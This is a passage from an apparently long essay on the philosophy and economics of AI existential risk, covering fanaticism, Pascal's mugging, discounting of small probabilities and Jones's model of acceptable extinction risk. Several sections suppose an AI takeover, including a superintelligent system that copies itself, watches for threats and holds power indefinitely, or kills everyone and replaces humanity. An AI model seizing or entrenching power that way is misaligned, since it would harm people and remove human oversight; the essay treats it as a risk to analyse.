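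Thorstad sets aside the most important possibility here, which is that AI itself will end the danger. A very capable AI system that shared humanity's goals might detect pandemics early, prevent wars and stop anyone from building a hostile system. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025) relies on this possibility. If there is a 10% chance that humanity could ever become almost perfectly safe, and a 10% chance that nothing else would kill everyone first, the value of preventing a catastrophe is divided by 100. That reduction hardly matters if the number of possible lives is 10⁵², the figure the essay uses.

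The reply works with much smaller numbers too. If lasting safety would lead to 10¹⁴ lives, even a 0.04% chance of it would add as many expected lives as the 40 billion in Thorstad's pessimistic case, and it is hard to be confident that the chance is lower. But as a commenter on the essay points out, the argument began with the simple claim that there are many future people to protect, and it now requires AI that can remove nearly all other risks, people who use it well and a population that grows very large. Most of the future's value then comes from one unlikely scenario, so whether to accept the argument depends on how much weight small probabilities should have, which is the question of fanaticism.

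### How long does anyone's influence last?

Even in a long future, an action today may make no lasting difference. Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* sets out four conditions for a project that tries to make one. The state it aims for must be much better than the alternative, and the project must make that state noticeably more likely. The better state must last once reached. The alternative must also be lasting, since otherwise the world would have reached the better state a little later even without the project.

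Ageing research mostly does not meet the last condition, because if scientists would eventually find the same treatment, an earlier discovery changes only the years in between. Preventing extinction easily meets it, because humanity would not evolve again. Preventing an AI takeover may meet it too. Greaves and MacAskill argue that a superintelligent system could copy itself indefinitely and watch for any threat, so whoever or whatever controlled it might stay in power for as long as civilisation lasted.

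The difficulty is knowing which actions help. Tarsney points out that forecasts of politics and the economy become less accurate the further ahead they reach, and that it is hard to find anyone in history who predicted the effects of their actions even a few centuries later. This is a stronger objection to plans for shaping the values of the year 3000 than to work on preventing extinction in the next few decades, because someone who stops a deadly virus from spreading does not have to predict what people will do over the following million years.

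To find out how much the uncertainty matters, Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. One produces 10,000 QALYs for certain, at $100 each, which is within the range of estimates for ageing research. The other slightly raises the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years, after which people would spread to other stars at a tenth of the speed of light. The model includes a constant yearly chance of an event that wipes out any difference the money made. Thorstad, who treats these events as extinctions, reports that the second option is better if that chance is below 0.0135% a year, or about 1.3% a century.

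Thorstad then assumes that each new colony takes a thousand years to fill up before people settle the next one. This makes settlement twenty times slower, and the chance now has to be below 0.145% a century. At the old threshold, the option with a certain benefit is now 500 times better. The speed of future settlement has no obvious connection to whether to fund ageing research today, and a theory that makes the choice depend so heavily on it is hard to use.

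Tarsney concludes that longtermism does well if one simply maximises expected value and is willing to rely on minuscule probabilities of enormous benefits. Without that willingness, he thinks the case for longtermism may depend on claims about the world that are plausible but far from obvious.

### Is it good to create happy people?

Some philosophers would reject the calculation even if its numbers were certain. They hold that a world cannot be worse unless it is worse for someone. If humanity died out, the people who would have been born later would not be deprived of anything, because they would never exist. On this view, extinction would be terrible for the people it killed, but the loss of future generations would not make it worse. Everyday morality offers some support for this view, since hardly anyone thinks that couples who choose not to have children wrong the children they might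 have had.

On the other side, the philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. The second kills only slightly more people, but Parfit thought it many times worse, because the survivors of the first could rebuild and their descendants might flourish for millions of years.

He also identified a problem for the person-affecting view. Almost any major policy affects who meets whom and when they have children, so within a few generations it leads to different people being born. Suppose a government buries nuclear waste carelessly and it poisons thousands of people 300 years later. Had the government been more careful, those particular people would never have existed, so it seems the policy was not worse for any of them. Most people still think it was wrong, which suggests that something matters besides the interests of particular people. But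 a person could agree about the waste and still deny that there is any reason to create happy lives, because they could care that future people live well, whoever they turn out to be, without wanting there to be more of them.

Greaves and MacAskill use this distinction to defend work on AI. If an AI system took over, it might fill the galaxy with other AI systems, which could have well-being. The future population would then be vast with or without a takeover, and AI safety would affect how well its members lived. So someone who sees no value in creating people could still be a longtermist. But this defence only works if many conscious beings exist after a takeover. If AI kills everybody and leaves nothing that can feel, the disagreement about the value of creating people matters again.

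### Would AI successors be worth as much?

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, uses a similar premise to argue against the usual longtermist case for delaying AI. Bostrom's argument applies directly to an asteroid that killed everyone, because it would leave the planet without a civilisation, but an AI system that killed everyone might build a civilisation of its own. Utilitarians are supposed to care equally about all beings with experiences, whatever they are made of, so Barnett argues that little of the future's value would be lost if AI successors had lives as good as human ones. He concludes that the case for delay depends on a preference for the human species.

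He doesn't deny that a takeover would be a disaster for the people it killed. But once the argument is about people now alive, a delay also deprives them of any medical advances that AI would have brought, so it is no longer obvious that they should want a delay.

Barnett accepts that a utilitarian could argue for delay on other grounds, for instance that AI systems would not be conscious or that a takeover would cause immense suffering. But he complains that longtermists seldom make those arguments in detail. Critics answer that the burden of proof is on him, because the claim that an AI civilisation would be as valuable as a human one is very strong. They add that AI systems would probably not care about what people value. Barnett replies that nobody has good evidence either way, and that an AI civilisation could also be better.

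Uncertainty about AI successors weakens the case for delay less than it may seem. If their future would on average be worth 90% as much as a human one, a takeover would still lose a tenth of the value. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, that is equivalent to losing 10¹⁵ lives. The longtermist case for delay disappears only if the two futures are worth almost exactly the same. If the AI future is worth more, the same reasoning favours letting AI take over. Barnett's argument therefore makes it less clear which outcome a utilitarian should prefer, but the stakes remain enormous.

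There are two reasons to think the human future is the safer choice. First, people care to some extent about well-being, while a system that took over because its training went wrong might have goals unconnected to anyone's well-being, including that of the machines it built. Second, a surviving humanity could study machine consciousness and later decide to create AI successors, but the replacement of humanity could not be undone. Neither point shows that an AI civilisation would be worthless, and the second supports a delay only if people would use the time to learn something.

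### When the future belongs to people now alive

If a treatment stopped ageing, we could live into the far future ourselves, whereas the debate so far treats that future as other people's. Gustafsson and Kosonen, in *Prudential Longtermism*, develop this point, which Bostrom made in 2003. They define a person as having prudential (self-interested) reasons for longtermism if most of the effect of present actions on that person's own expected well-being lies in the far future.

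They start with someone aged 30 who has 50 years left. If anti-ageing treatment works, the yearly risk of death stays at 0.13%, the US rate at about that age, and life expectancy is 1/0.0013, or about 770 years. On average, 94 of those years fall within the next century and 676 come later. If q is the chance that treatment works for this person, the later years outweigh the earlier ones when

676q > 94q + 50(1 − q),

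which is true if q is above about 8%.

Gustafsson and Kosonen also define a strong version, in which the far future contains at least 10,000 times as many of a person's expected years as the next century does. Stopping ageing cannot achieve that, because accidents would kill almost everyone within 10,000 years. They think uploading (scanning a brain and running it on a computer) might. But an upload that lasted a million years would gradually forget its original life. If it kept 99% of its psychology each year, and the person's stake in its future shrank at the same rate, all those years would be worth only about 99 ordinary ones. The strong version therefore relies on making enormous numbers of copies and on the view, which many people will not accept, that each copy's well-being counts as a benefit to the original person.

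The weak version is easier to accept, and it matters more for setting priorities. Like ordinary longtermism, it supports preventing extinction, but it also supports funding research on ageing, because a person has to be alive to enjoy the future. Gustafsson and Kosonen add that the weak version recommends accepting greater existential risks from AI than ordinary longtermism would, since faster progress in AI might bring life extension in time.

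An obvious objection is that people can wait and see. Everyone now alive will find out within a normal lifetime whether they will live for centuries. They need to do very little now to prepare for the year 2900, and can make long-term plans if treatment arrives. Funding research can't wait, but the objector can reply that wanting to survive the next 50 years is ordinary prudence, which doesn't need a new name.

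The objection is right that the theory recommends few new actions, but that is no reason to leave out the later years when deciding how much to spend on surviving the next 50. A treatment that offers 700 extra years is worth more than one that offers seven, even though a person has to pay for both now.

The people with the most to gain soon are also the least able to wait. An 80-year-old American can expect to live about 8.4 more years. If a treatment could restore the yearly risk of death that people have at 30, the same calculation gives a threshold of only 1.4%, because the 80-year-old has so little ordinary life left to weigh against the extra centuries. But the treatment would have to arrive within those few years, whereas a 30-year-old can wait for decades.

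## Should very small probabilities be allowed to decide?

Suppose a charity can either save 1,000 people for certain or take a one-in-ten-billion chance of saving 10¹⁶ people. The gamble saves

10⁻¹⁰ × 10¹⁶ = 1 million

people in expectation, so its expected value is a thousand times that of the sure option. Yet if the charity takes the gamble, 1,000 people will almost certainly die for nothing.

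The result also depends on a probability that nobody can measure. If the chance is one in 100 trillion rather than one in 10 billion, the gamble saves only 100 people in expectation, a tenth as many as the sure option. Both chances feel practically impossible, and no experience could teach anyone to tell them apart. The gamble's payoff of 10¹⁶ lives is one estimate of how many people could live if humanity survives, so the longtermist case for AI safety can depend on such guesses.

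In decision theory, fanaticism is the view that however good a guaranteed outcome is, and however small the chance of winning a prize, taking the chance is better if the prize is large enough.

### Pascal's mugging

The best-known objection to fanaticism comes from Yudkowsky's blog post *Pascal's Mugging*, about a mugger who threatens to kill an astronomical number of people. Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) rewrites the story as a dialogue with Blaise Pascal. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks for Pascal's wallet and promises to bring back ten times its contents the next day. Pascal puts the chance that he will at 1 in 1,000. The mugger raises his offer to 2,000 times the contents, but Pascal replies that such a large repayment is much less likely.

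The mugger then claims to have magical powers. Pascal doubts it, but he admits to a one in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶) chance that the mugger has them and will keep any promise he makes. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return. The expected gain is

10¹⁸ / 10¹⁶ = 100 happy days,

for the price of one. Pascal believes in maximising expected utility, so he hands over the wallet.

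One reply is that a promise becomes less believable as it grows, as Pascal noticed when he and the mugger were talking about money. If every tenfold increase in the promise made it ten times less likely to be kept, the mugger would gain nothing by promising more. But Pascal would have to be sure of that rule. If he thinks there is even a small chance that the mugger can deliver any amount he promises, a large enough promise will outweigh his doubts.

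Pascal could also point out that some other magical being might reward him for keeping his wallet. He has no more evidence for one story than for the other, so they cancel out. This is a good reply to a stranger in an alley, but it doesn't apply when the evidence favours one side. Deflecting an asteroid is more likely to save humanity than to destroy it, even if the asteroid would probably have missed.

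The problem does not depend on magic either. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks for a pint of beer, and his argument relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect it.

### The argument for fanaticism

Most people conclude that Pascal should keep his wallet, but it is surprisingly hard to explain why. Suppose the charity can save 1,000 people for certain, and someone offers it a 99% chance of saving 10,000 instead. That seems a good trade. The next offer is a 98.01% chance of saving 100,000, which seems better still. Each trade lowers the chance by a hundredth of its current value and makes the prize ten times larger. After 2,000 trades, the chance of saving anyone is

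0.99²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0000000019,

or about two in a billion. If every trade was an improvement, the final gamble must be better than saving 1,000 people for certain. More trades would make the chance as small as anyone liked.

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) tells a similar story about a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then for a slightly lower chance of 100 years, and so on. After 50,000 trades, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living longer, and dies that night.

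There are only two ways to avoid this result. One is to accept that each trade is an improvement but hold that the last gamble is still worse than the starting point. This means giving up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. This is a serious drawback, because a person with such preferences would pay a small fee for each of the 2,000 trades and then pay again to return to the starting point.

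The other way is to refuse one of the trades, which means that at some point a slightly lower chance of success is unacceptable however large the prize. Beckstead and Thomas show how odd this is. Suppose a raffle has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people, and the prize is then changed so that a win saves 10,000 people 99 times out of 100 and 999 people the other time. This is clearly better, since a win will almost certainly save ten times as many people and at worst will save one fewer. A second change makes it 100,000 people or 998. After 1,000 such changes, a win saves a vast number of people 99 times out of 100 and otherwise saves nobody. The chance of saving anyone has fallen from 10% to 9.9%, so anyone who accepts every change cannot also hold that no prize would make up for that loss.

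Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2022) accepts the fanatical conclusion. He says people should distrust their instincts here because they handle small probabilities badly. In one study he cites, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. But he concedes that some readers will find it easier to refuse a trade than to accept fanaticism.

Fanaticism has strange results of its own. In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize is two lives saved if that happens on the first toss, four on the second, eight on the third and so on. The expected number of lives saved is

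½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which is infinite. A person who maximises expected lives would therefore swap any prize they had won, however large, for another go. The game is then better than every one of its own possible results. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any fanatical theory runs into a similar problem unless it gives up another very plausible principle. They also argue that a fanatic must prefer any chance at all of an infinite good to any finite good. In Wilkinson's example, a donor with $2,000 would have to let someone die of malaria in order to fund research that has a minuscule chance of creating infinitely many happy lives.

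Because both sides have serious problems, some philosophers look for a position in between. *In Defence of Moderation* argues that fanatics also face the hardest problems for moderate views, so there is little reason to give up common sense. Tarsney (2026) argues in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* that rational people may differ in how much weight they give to extreme risks, and that only the most extreme forms of fanaticism and its opposite are irrational.

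### Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

The simplest alternative to fanaticism is to treat very small probabilities as zero. In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, the philosopher Petra Kosonen lists some proposed thresholds. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, because reasonable people ignore that possibility. The mathematician Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768 for a similar reason. The philosopher Bradley Monton suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion, but thinks people can reasonably choose different thresholds.

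Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds would both rule out the charity's gamble. Monton's is low enough to allow it, even if the chance of success is only one in 100 trillion, but it would still rule out Pascal handing over his wallet.

Monton's main argument is that we live only once. Maximising expected value works well over a long series of bets, because wins eventually make up for losses, but nobody lives long enough to win a bet with odds of one in ten billion. Wilkinson replies that moral decisions are different, because many people make them and some of their gambles will succeed. This reply works only if there are a great many gamblers. Even if a million charities each took the original gamble, they would together give up a billion certain rescues for a 1 in 10,000 chance that any succeeded.

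Another philosopher, Nicholas Smith, argues from the limits of human precision. Nobody can calculate probabilities exactly, so any rule for making decisions must allow a margin of error. Since people may ignore outcomes with a probability of zero, they may also ignore outcomes with a probability very close to zero. Wilkinson objects that this new rule would need its own margin of error, which would let people ignore slightly more probable outcomes, and that repeating this step would eventually let them ignore everything.

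A more practical problem is that the answer depends on how finely someone divides up the possibilities. If the risk of extinction this century is 10% and is spread evenly over time, the risk in any particular hour is about one in 9 million. Buffon's rule would dismiss each hour's risk, and so the whole 10%. Pruss (2022) points out that small chances also add up over many decisions, and suggests applying the rule to a whole policy instead of to each choice.

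A more careful version, tail discounting, ranks all the possible outcomes of an option from worst to best and ignores only the extreme ends, so it no longer matters whether someone counts by the hour or by the century. But the exact threshold still matters enormously. Beckstead and Thomas show that a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives just below the threshold would be no better than a chance of creating a single life just above it. Kosonen adds that a person who follows the rule may pay for something they could have kept for free.

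### Putting a ceiling on value

A person can also accept small probabilities but deny that the possible outcomes are so valuable. If utility is bounded, extra lives add less and less value as the total approaches a ceiling. Suppose no outcome can count for more than 10 trillion lives. A one-in-ten-billion chance of even the best outcome is then worth at most 1,000 lives, and the charity has no reason to gamble. Many economists favour a ceiling because it fits standard decision theory and removes the St Petersburg paradox.

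But nobody has a good way of deciding how high the ceiling should be, and having a ceiling leads to odd choices. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that ten billion years of happy life is close to the ceiling. A coin toss that gives ten billion years on heads and an hour of misery on tails would then be better than one that gives 10⁸⁰ years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. It seems absurd to give up so much happy life to avoid one extra second of misery.

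The value of saving a life would also depend on unrelated events. If enough people had lived well in distant galaxies long ago, the universe's value would already be close to the ceiling, and ending poverty on Earth would hardly matter. Wilkinson makes the same objection using ancient Egypt as the example.

A person who believes in bounded utility might still prefer a small cut in extinction risk to saving one life for certain. If humanity will probably survive and flourish, the world is already likely to end up near the ceiling on utility, so saving one more life adds almost nothing. Preventing extinction still adds a great deal, because extinction would leave the world far below that ceiling.

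### Avoiding unknown probabilities

Some people object to guessed probabilities more than to small ones. Suppose one urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn whichever colour wins, although red and black cannot both have a less than even chance in the second. Economists call this preference ambiguity aversion.

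A simple way to apply ambiguity aversion is to judge each option by the worst probability that seems plausible. For a donation to AI safety or ageing research, the worst case is that the money achieves nothing, so both rank below a charity with well-measured results. But a government using this rule to decide whether to allow superintelligence should assume that the extinction risk is at the high end of the estimates, which is a reason to delay. Ambiguity aversion can therefore lead people to spend less on AI safety while being more reluctant to build superintelligence.

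The preference may not be rational. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, argue that under general conditions, people who have it will give up something they could have kept for free and get nothing in return. Kosonen finds the same fault in tail discounting. Some people may still think the fault worth accepting to avoid relying on guesses.

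### Why large estimates should shrink

None of these rules deals with the more ordinary problem that very large estimates are often wrong. Suppose 100 projects each do one unit of good, and researchers' estimates of them typically miss by about one unit in either direction. The highest of the 100 estimates will be about 3.5 on average. A donor who picks that project will be disappointed, even though the estimates are not biased as a group. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. It is worst when people choose the best of many opportunities and have only weak evidence for each.

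Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, applied a related idea to charity in a 2011 blog post, "Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally". He argues that donors should combine each estimate with a prior, meaning what they would have expected before they saw it. If the prior and the error both follow a bell curve, each number counts in proportion to 1 divided by its spread squared:

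combined estimate = (prior / prior spread² + estimate / error²) / (1 / prior spread² + 1 / error²).

Suppose similar projects do about 1 unit of good, with a spread of 1. Someone claims that a new project does 1,000 units, but the error in this estimate is also 1,000. The result is

(1 + 1,000 / 1,000,000) / (1 + 1 / 1,000,000) ≈ 1.001.

The very high estimate has made almost no difference. A project with a modest estimate of 3 and an error of 1 would come out at 2, so it would be the better choice.

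This reasoning explains why Pascal should keep his wallet, and it doesn't require a threshold or a ceiling. The mugger's word is such poor evidence that it should hardly change what Pascal already believed about strangers who make promises.

But the result depends on the shape of the prior. On a bell curve with a spread of 1, a project worth 1,000 is so unlikely that almost no evidence could establish it. Real projects vary much more. Estimates of the cost-effectiveness of health programmes tend to have a heavy tail, meaning a few programmes are many times better than the typical one. Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century, and the campaign to eradicate it achieved far more than most health programmes.

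Suppose instead that 999 projects in 1,000 are worth 1 unit and the other is worth 1,000. Before anyone studies a project, its expected value is about 2. An estimate of 1,000 with an error of 1,000 raises this only to about 2.6. If better evidence reduces the error to 250, the expected value rises to about 750, compared with 1.02 under the bell-curve prior. Good evidence can therefore justify a very large estimate when the prior is heavy-tailed, though weak evidence still deserves little weight.

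A heavy enough tail brings back the original problem. Suppose one project in 1,000 is worth 1,000 units, one in a million is worth a million, and so on without limit. Each rarer group of projects adds as much to the average as the group before it, so the average is infinite.

Uncertainty can also make a gamble look better. Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, cites the point that when an argument implies a very low probability for a huge event, the chance that the argument is wrong may be much larger than that probability. Suppose an expert calculates that the charity's chance of success is one in 100 trillion, but there is a 1% chance that the expert is wrong and the true figure is one in ten billion. The overall chance is then about one in a trillion, so the gamble saves 10,000 people in expectation, ten times as many as the sure option.

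Chappell's argument is a good reason not to dismiss an extreme possibility just because one model makes it look unlikely, but it doesn't show that a particular donation will make the good outcome more likely. For AI safety, estimates of what money achieves should therefore be shrunk more than estimates of the total risk. The claim that $100 saves a trillion lives comes from multiplying a guess about the effect of money by a guess about the size of the future, and each guess could be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

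### Is AI safety a long shot?

The total risk from AI is not tiny on most estimates, and a person who would wear a seatbelt has no reason to ignore it. Many researchers put it at several per cent, and even the superforecasters' 0.38% is 38 times Buffon's threshold.

A single donor, however, will almost certainly make no difference to whether humanity survives. On Greaves and MacAskill's guess that $1 billion would cut the risk by 1 in 100,000, a donation of $10,000 would cut it by 1 in 10 billion, which is the same as the charity's chance of success in the opening example.

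In *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, Kosonen (2023) argues that ignoring small probabilities does not undermine longtermism. She argues that the total risk is too high to ignore, and she thinks enough people can be expected to live in the future even without space settlement or digital minds. She considers the strongest objection to be that each person has only a small effect, and answers it with the example of an asteroid heading for Earth.

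Suppose there are a million missile sites, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of stopping the asteroid. If they all fire, the chance that at least one succeeds is more than 99.99%. But under Buffon's rule, each site's chance is too small to count, so if firing has any downside, nobody fires and everyone dies. A sensible rule has to take into account what the crews can achieve together, so it must also take into account what everyone working on AI safety can achieve together.

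Ignoring small changes in probability can be harmful even without a catastrophe. For example, a rescue service might spin a wheel with 1,000 equal sectors, each marked with 2,000 lives, to decide how many people it will save. Someone offers to add one life to every sector in exchange for removing 1,001 lives from one of them. Anybody who ignores chances of 1 in 1,000 will accept, because the gain is certain and the loss is unlikely. If the offer is repeated for each sector in turn, every sector gains 1,000 lives and loses 1,001, so the service is certain to save one person fewer than before.

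The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares work on such causes to voting. Andrew Gelman and colleagues estimated that an average American voter had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. If the better candidate's policies were worth $100 to each of 330 million people, the total benefit would be $33 billion, and one vote would be worth $550 in expectation. Few people think that voting for this reason is a case of Pascal's mugging.

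The comparison with voting shows that supporting a cause isn't fanatical just because each person's effect is small. But the effect of a vote is much easier to assess than that of a donation to AI safety. Officials count every vote, a vote for a candidate can only help that candidate win, and past elections show how often results are close. AI safety has no such record, so donors don't know how much work is needed, and some of the research they fund may backfire.

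A more useful question is therefore how much the whole effort could achieve. Suppose that $10 billion of safety work would lower the extinction risk by one percentage point. If every dollar contributed equally, a $10,000 donation would have a one in 100 million chance of preventing extinction, and would save an expected 82 of the people now alive. The same $10,000 spent on bednets, at $4,000 a life, would save two or three. On these assumptions, the case for the donation doesn't depend on future generations or astronomical numbers.

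If the whole $10 billion had only a one in ten billion chance of preventing extinction, all the donors together would still be very unlikely to prevent it, and only a vast future could justify the spending. On Greaves and MacAskill's guess, which lies between the two cases, $10,000 saves 0.8 of a living person in expectation, so bednets do better unless future people count. The next $10,000 may also achieve less than the average, because earlier donors may have already paid for the most promising research.

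For those cases, Tarsney offers an argument that does not assume expected value is the right guide. He starts from the principle, which nearly everyone accepts, that one option is better than another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some. Nobody knows how much good and bad there is in the world, and this uncertainty spans billions of lives' worth of value. When the uncertainty is large enough, an option with a higher expected value will often give a better chance of reaching every level, even if the option is unlikely to succeed.

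The argument has a limit, which is roughly

smallest chance that must win = size of the sure gain / spread of the background uncertainty.

If the spread is 10 billion lives, a chance of a large enough prize must beat one certain rescue when that chance is above one in 10 billion. For 1,000 certain rescues, the threshold is one in 10 million. The charity's chance in the opening example is a thousand times lower than that, so the charity may reasonably refuse the gamble. A donor who could save 2.5 people by spending $10,000 on bednets would have to choose AI safety instead only if the donation's chance of success were above about one in 4 billion. The chance is well above this on the more optimistic assumption about AI safety. It is slightly below it on Greaves and MacAskill's guess, so the donor could then reasonably choose either.

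### Ageing research is a gamble too

A single donor to ageing research is also unlikely to make a difference, even though people who find AI safety too speculative sometimes treat ageing research as the safe alternative. At the broader estimate of $1,050 per year of healthy life, $10,000 buys about 9.5 years in expectation. If bringing a treatment forward by a day would give ten more years to each of 100,000 people, the donation is equivalent to a 1 in 105,000 chance of doing so, which is too small to count under Buffon's threshold. At the narrower estimate of $42, the chance is about 1 in 4,200, which is large enough to count.

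The same donation can also be described as certain to bring the treatment forward by 0.8 seconds. The expected benefit is identical, but there is no small probability for Buffon's rule to exclude. Nobody knows which description is closer to the truth, because research sometimes advances steadily and sometimes depends on one discovery. A donor who helps to fund the TAME trial, for example, may give the last $10,000 it needs or may give to a trial that never starts.

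Ageing research still has an advantage over AI safety for someone who dislikes long shots. Its expected benefit does not depend on an enormous number of future lives, and donors can stop funding a drug that fails its trials. But a donor who mainly wants to be confident of saving someone should instead fund existing treatments for non-communicable diseases, where the same $10,000 would save nearly three people.

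## How much extinction risk would longer lives justify?

A society that develops advanced AI gets both the cures and the danger, and economists have tried to work out how much danger the benefits could justify. The best-known attempt, *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024, first circulated as a working paper in 2023), weighs faster growth and longer lives against the chance that AI kills everyone.

### When to switch the AI off

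Jones imagines a planner who acts for everyone's benefit and chooses how long to run an advanced AI. While the AI runs, consumption (what people spend on goods and services) grows by 10% a year, and the risk of extinction is 1% a year. After the planner switches it off, consumption stays at the level it has reached.

One more year of AI raises consumption by a fraction g and carries a chance δ of ending every life. To compare the two, the planner needs v, the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Jones puts a year of American life at about $250,000 and average consumption at about $40,000, so v is about 6. Another year of AI is worthwhile while δ × v is less than g, and the planner stops when

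v = g / δ.

With 10% growth and a 1% risk, g / δ is 10. The planner therefore starts the AI and runs it until people are so rich that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. How long that takes depends on risk aversion, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. When consumption doubles, the value of another dollar falls to half if risk aversion is 1 (known as logarithmic utility), to a quarter if it is 2, and to an eighth if it is 3.

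| Risk aversion | Years the AI runs | Rise in consumption | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2%, g / δ is only 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner never starts, even with logarithmic utility.

This jump from 40 years to none occurs because the planner in the first row gains little from the gamble. On Jones's scale, a year of life at today's consumption is worth 6, and a year at 55 times that consumption is worth 10. A two-thirds chance of 10 is worth 6.7, only 12% more than the 6 the planner has without gambling, so a somewhat higher risk wipes out the gain.

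Poorer people have more reason to accept the risk. At a risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at only 2.5 years of consumption, and would start the AI even at a 2% yearly risk. In an interview for SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, Jones says that the entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate more risk than the average person.

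### Why extra wealth is worth so little

At a risk aversion of 2, Jones's measure of well-being is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's and being dead counts as zero. Today's consumption gives 6, doubling it gives 6.5, multiplying it by ten gives 6.9, and no amount of consumption gives more than 7. In a later talk, Jones says that people do not need a fourth flat-screen television but do need more years to enjoy what they have.

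Unlimited wealth would therefore add only a sixth to the value of a year of life, and a planner who could have it immediately should refuse if the risk of extinction were above one in seven. Jones's limit is half that, 7.1%, because ordinary growth of 2% a year would eventually bring much of the gain anyway. Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, so unlimited wealth would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing, and most estimates of people's risk aversion are above 1, the level that logarithmic utility assumes.

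Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, reports the economist Philip Trammell's objection that new products can raise the ceiling. For example, someone with unlimited money a thousand years ago could not have bought antibiotics. But antibiotics are a medicine, and Jones treats longer life as a separate benefit.

### Why longer lives are different

In Jones's second model, the planner chooses once between permanent AI and no AI. AI brings an immediate, one-off extinction risk. If people survive, consumption grows faster and the mortality hazard may fall as well, from 1% a year to 0.5%. With a risk aversion of 2, the value of the future per person now alive is

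7 / (r + m) − 1 / (r + m + g),

where r is the discount rate, set at 1%, and m is the mortality hazard. The first term is what the future would be worth if everyone were already at the ceiling, and the second subtracts what they miss while consumption is still below it. The three cases are:

- No AI, with 2% growth and 1% mortality: 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325
- AI with 10% growth and 1% mortality: 7/0.02 − 1/0.12 ≈ 342
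- AI with 10% growth and 0.5% mortality: 7/0.015 − 1/0.115 ≈ 458

The highest acceptable risk is the one that makes the gamble exactly as good as having no AI. That risk is 4.9% (1 − 325/342) without the fall in mortality and 29% (1 − 325/458) with it. Jones repeats the calculation for other levels of risk aversion and for a "singularity" that immediately makes consumption infinite.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
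|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

For a risk-averse planner, longer lives matter far more than wealth. Halving mortality would justify a risk of about 26% at a risk aversion of 2 even if AI did nothing for growth. Another dollar is worth less to someone who already has many, but in this model an extra year of life is as good as the year before it, apart from discounting. Jones describes lower mortality as being "in the same units" as extinction risk, since both change people's chance of being alive. If wealth is left out altogether, the acceptable risk is

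1 − (r + new mortality) / (r + old mortality) = 1 − 1.5% / 2% = 25%.

The same calculation applies to a selfish person who discounts their own future by 1% a year, so the result does not depend on future generations.

Longer lives could justify a substantial risk of extinction even if greater wealth justified very little. *The Economics of p(doom)* considers AI that raises growth to 30% a year, with a discount rate of 3%. The acceptable one-off risk of extinction is 45% with logarithmic utility, 0.28% at a risk aversion of 1.5 and about 0.001% at 2. The last two figures are so low largely because the results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which life would be no better than death. At a risk aversion of 2, a year of life would then be worth about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with the six that Jones derives from the value of a statistical life. These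 calculations leave out any gain in lifespan. If AI also lowered mortality by half a percentage point, the acceptable risk would rise to about 17% at a risk aversion of either 1.5 or 2.

### Halving death rates would not double lifespans

Jones's model gives people of every age the same 1% chance of dying each year. A newborn and a 90-year-old can therefore both expect another 100 years, or 200 if that chance is halved. By the eight-year rule, halving real death rates would add only about eight years. Curing both cancer and heart disease, which Jones mentions, would have roughly that effect.

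The table applies the simple formula to more realistic lifespans. It leaves out wealth, takes the average person's remaining 40 years as its baseline, and converts each lifespan to a constant mortality hazard.

| Average remaining life, without and with AI | Acceptable risk, 1% discount rate | 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 200 years (Jones) | 25% | 13% |
| 40 and 48 years (death rates halved at every age) | 12% | 8% |
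| 40 and 1,400 years (full rejuvenation) | 69% | 44% |

The widely quoted 25% is therefore about double the risk that curing the major diseases would justify, and much lower than the risk that ending ageing would justify. Bostrom's timing models assume an end to ageing. But these risk figures assume that everyone gets the treatment immediately and that nobody would get it without AI. Suppose ordinary medicine would lower mortality from 1% to 0.75% in Jones's model, and AI would lower it to 0.5%. The acceptable risk then falls from 25% to 14%, because only the reduction from 0.75% to 0.5% is due to AI.

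### Is a death from cancer the same as a death in an extinction?

Jones's calculation depends on treating a death from cancer and a death from AI as equal losses. In his talk, he says that each person dies from one or the other, and that only the total risk matters.

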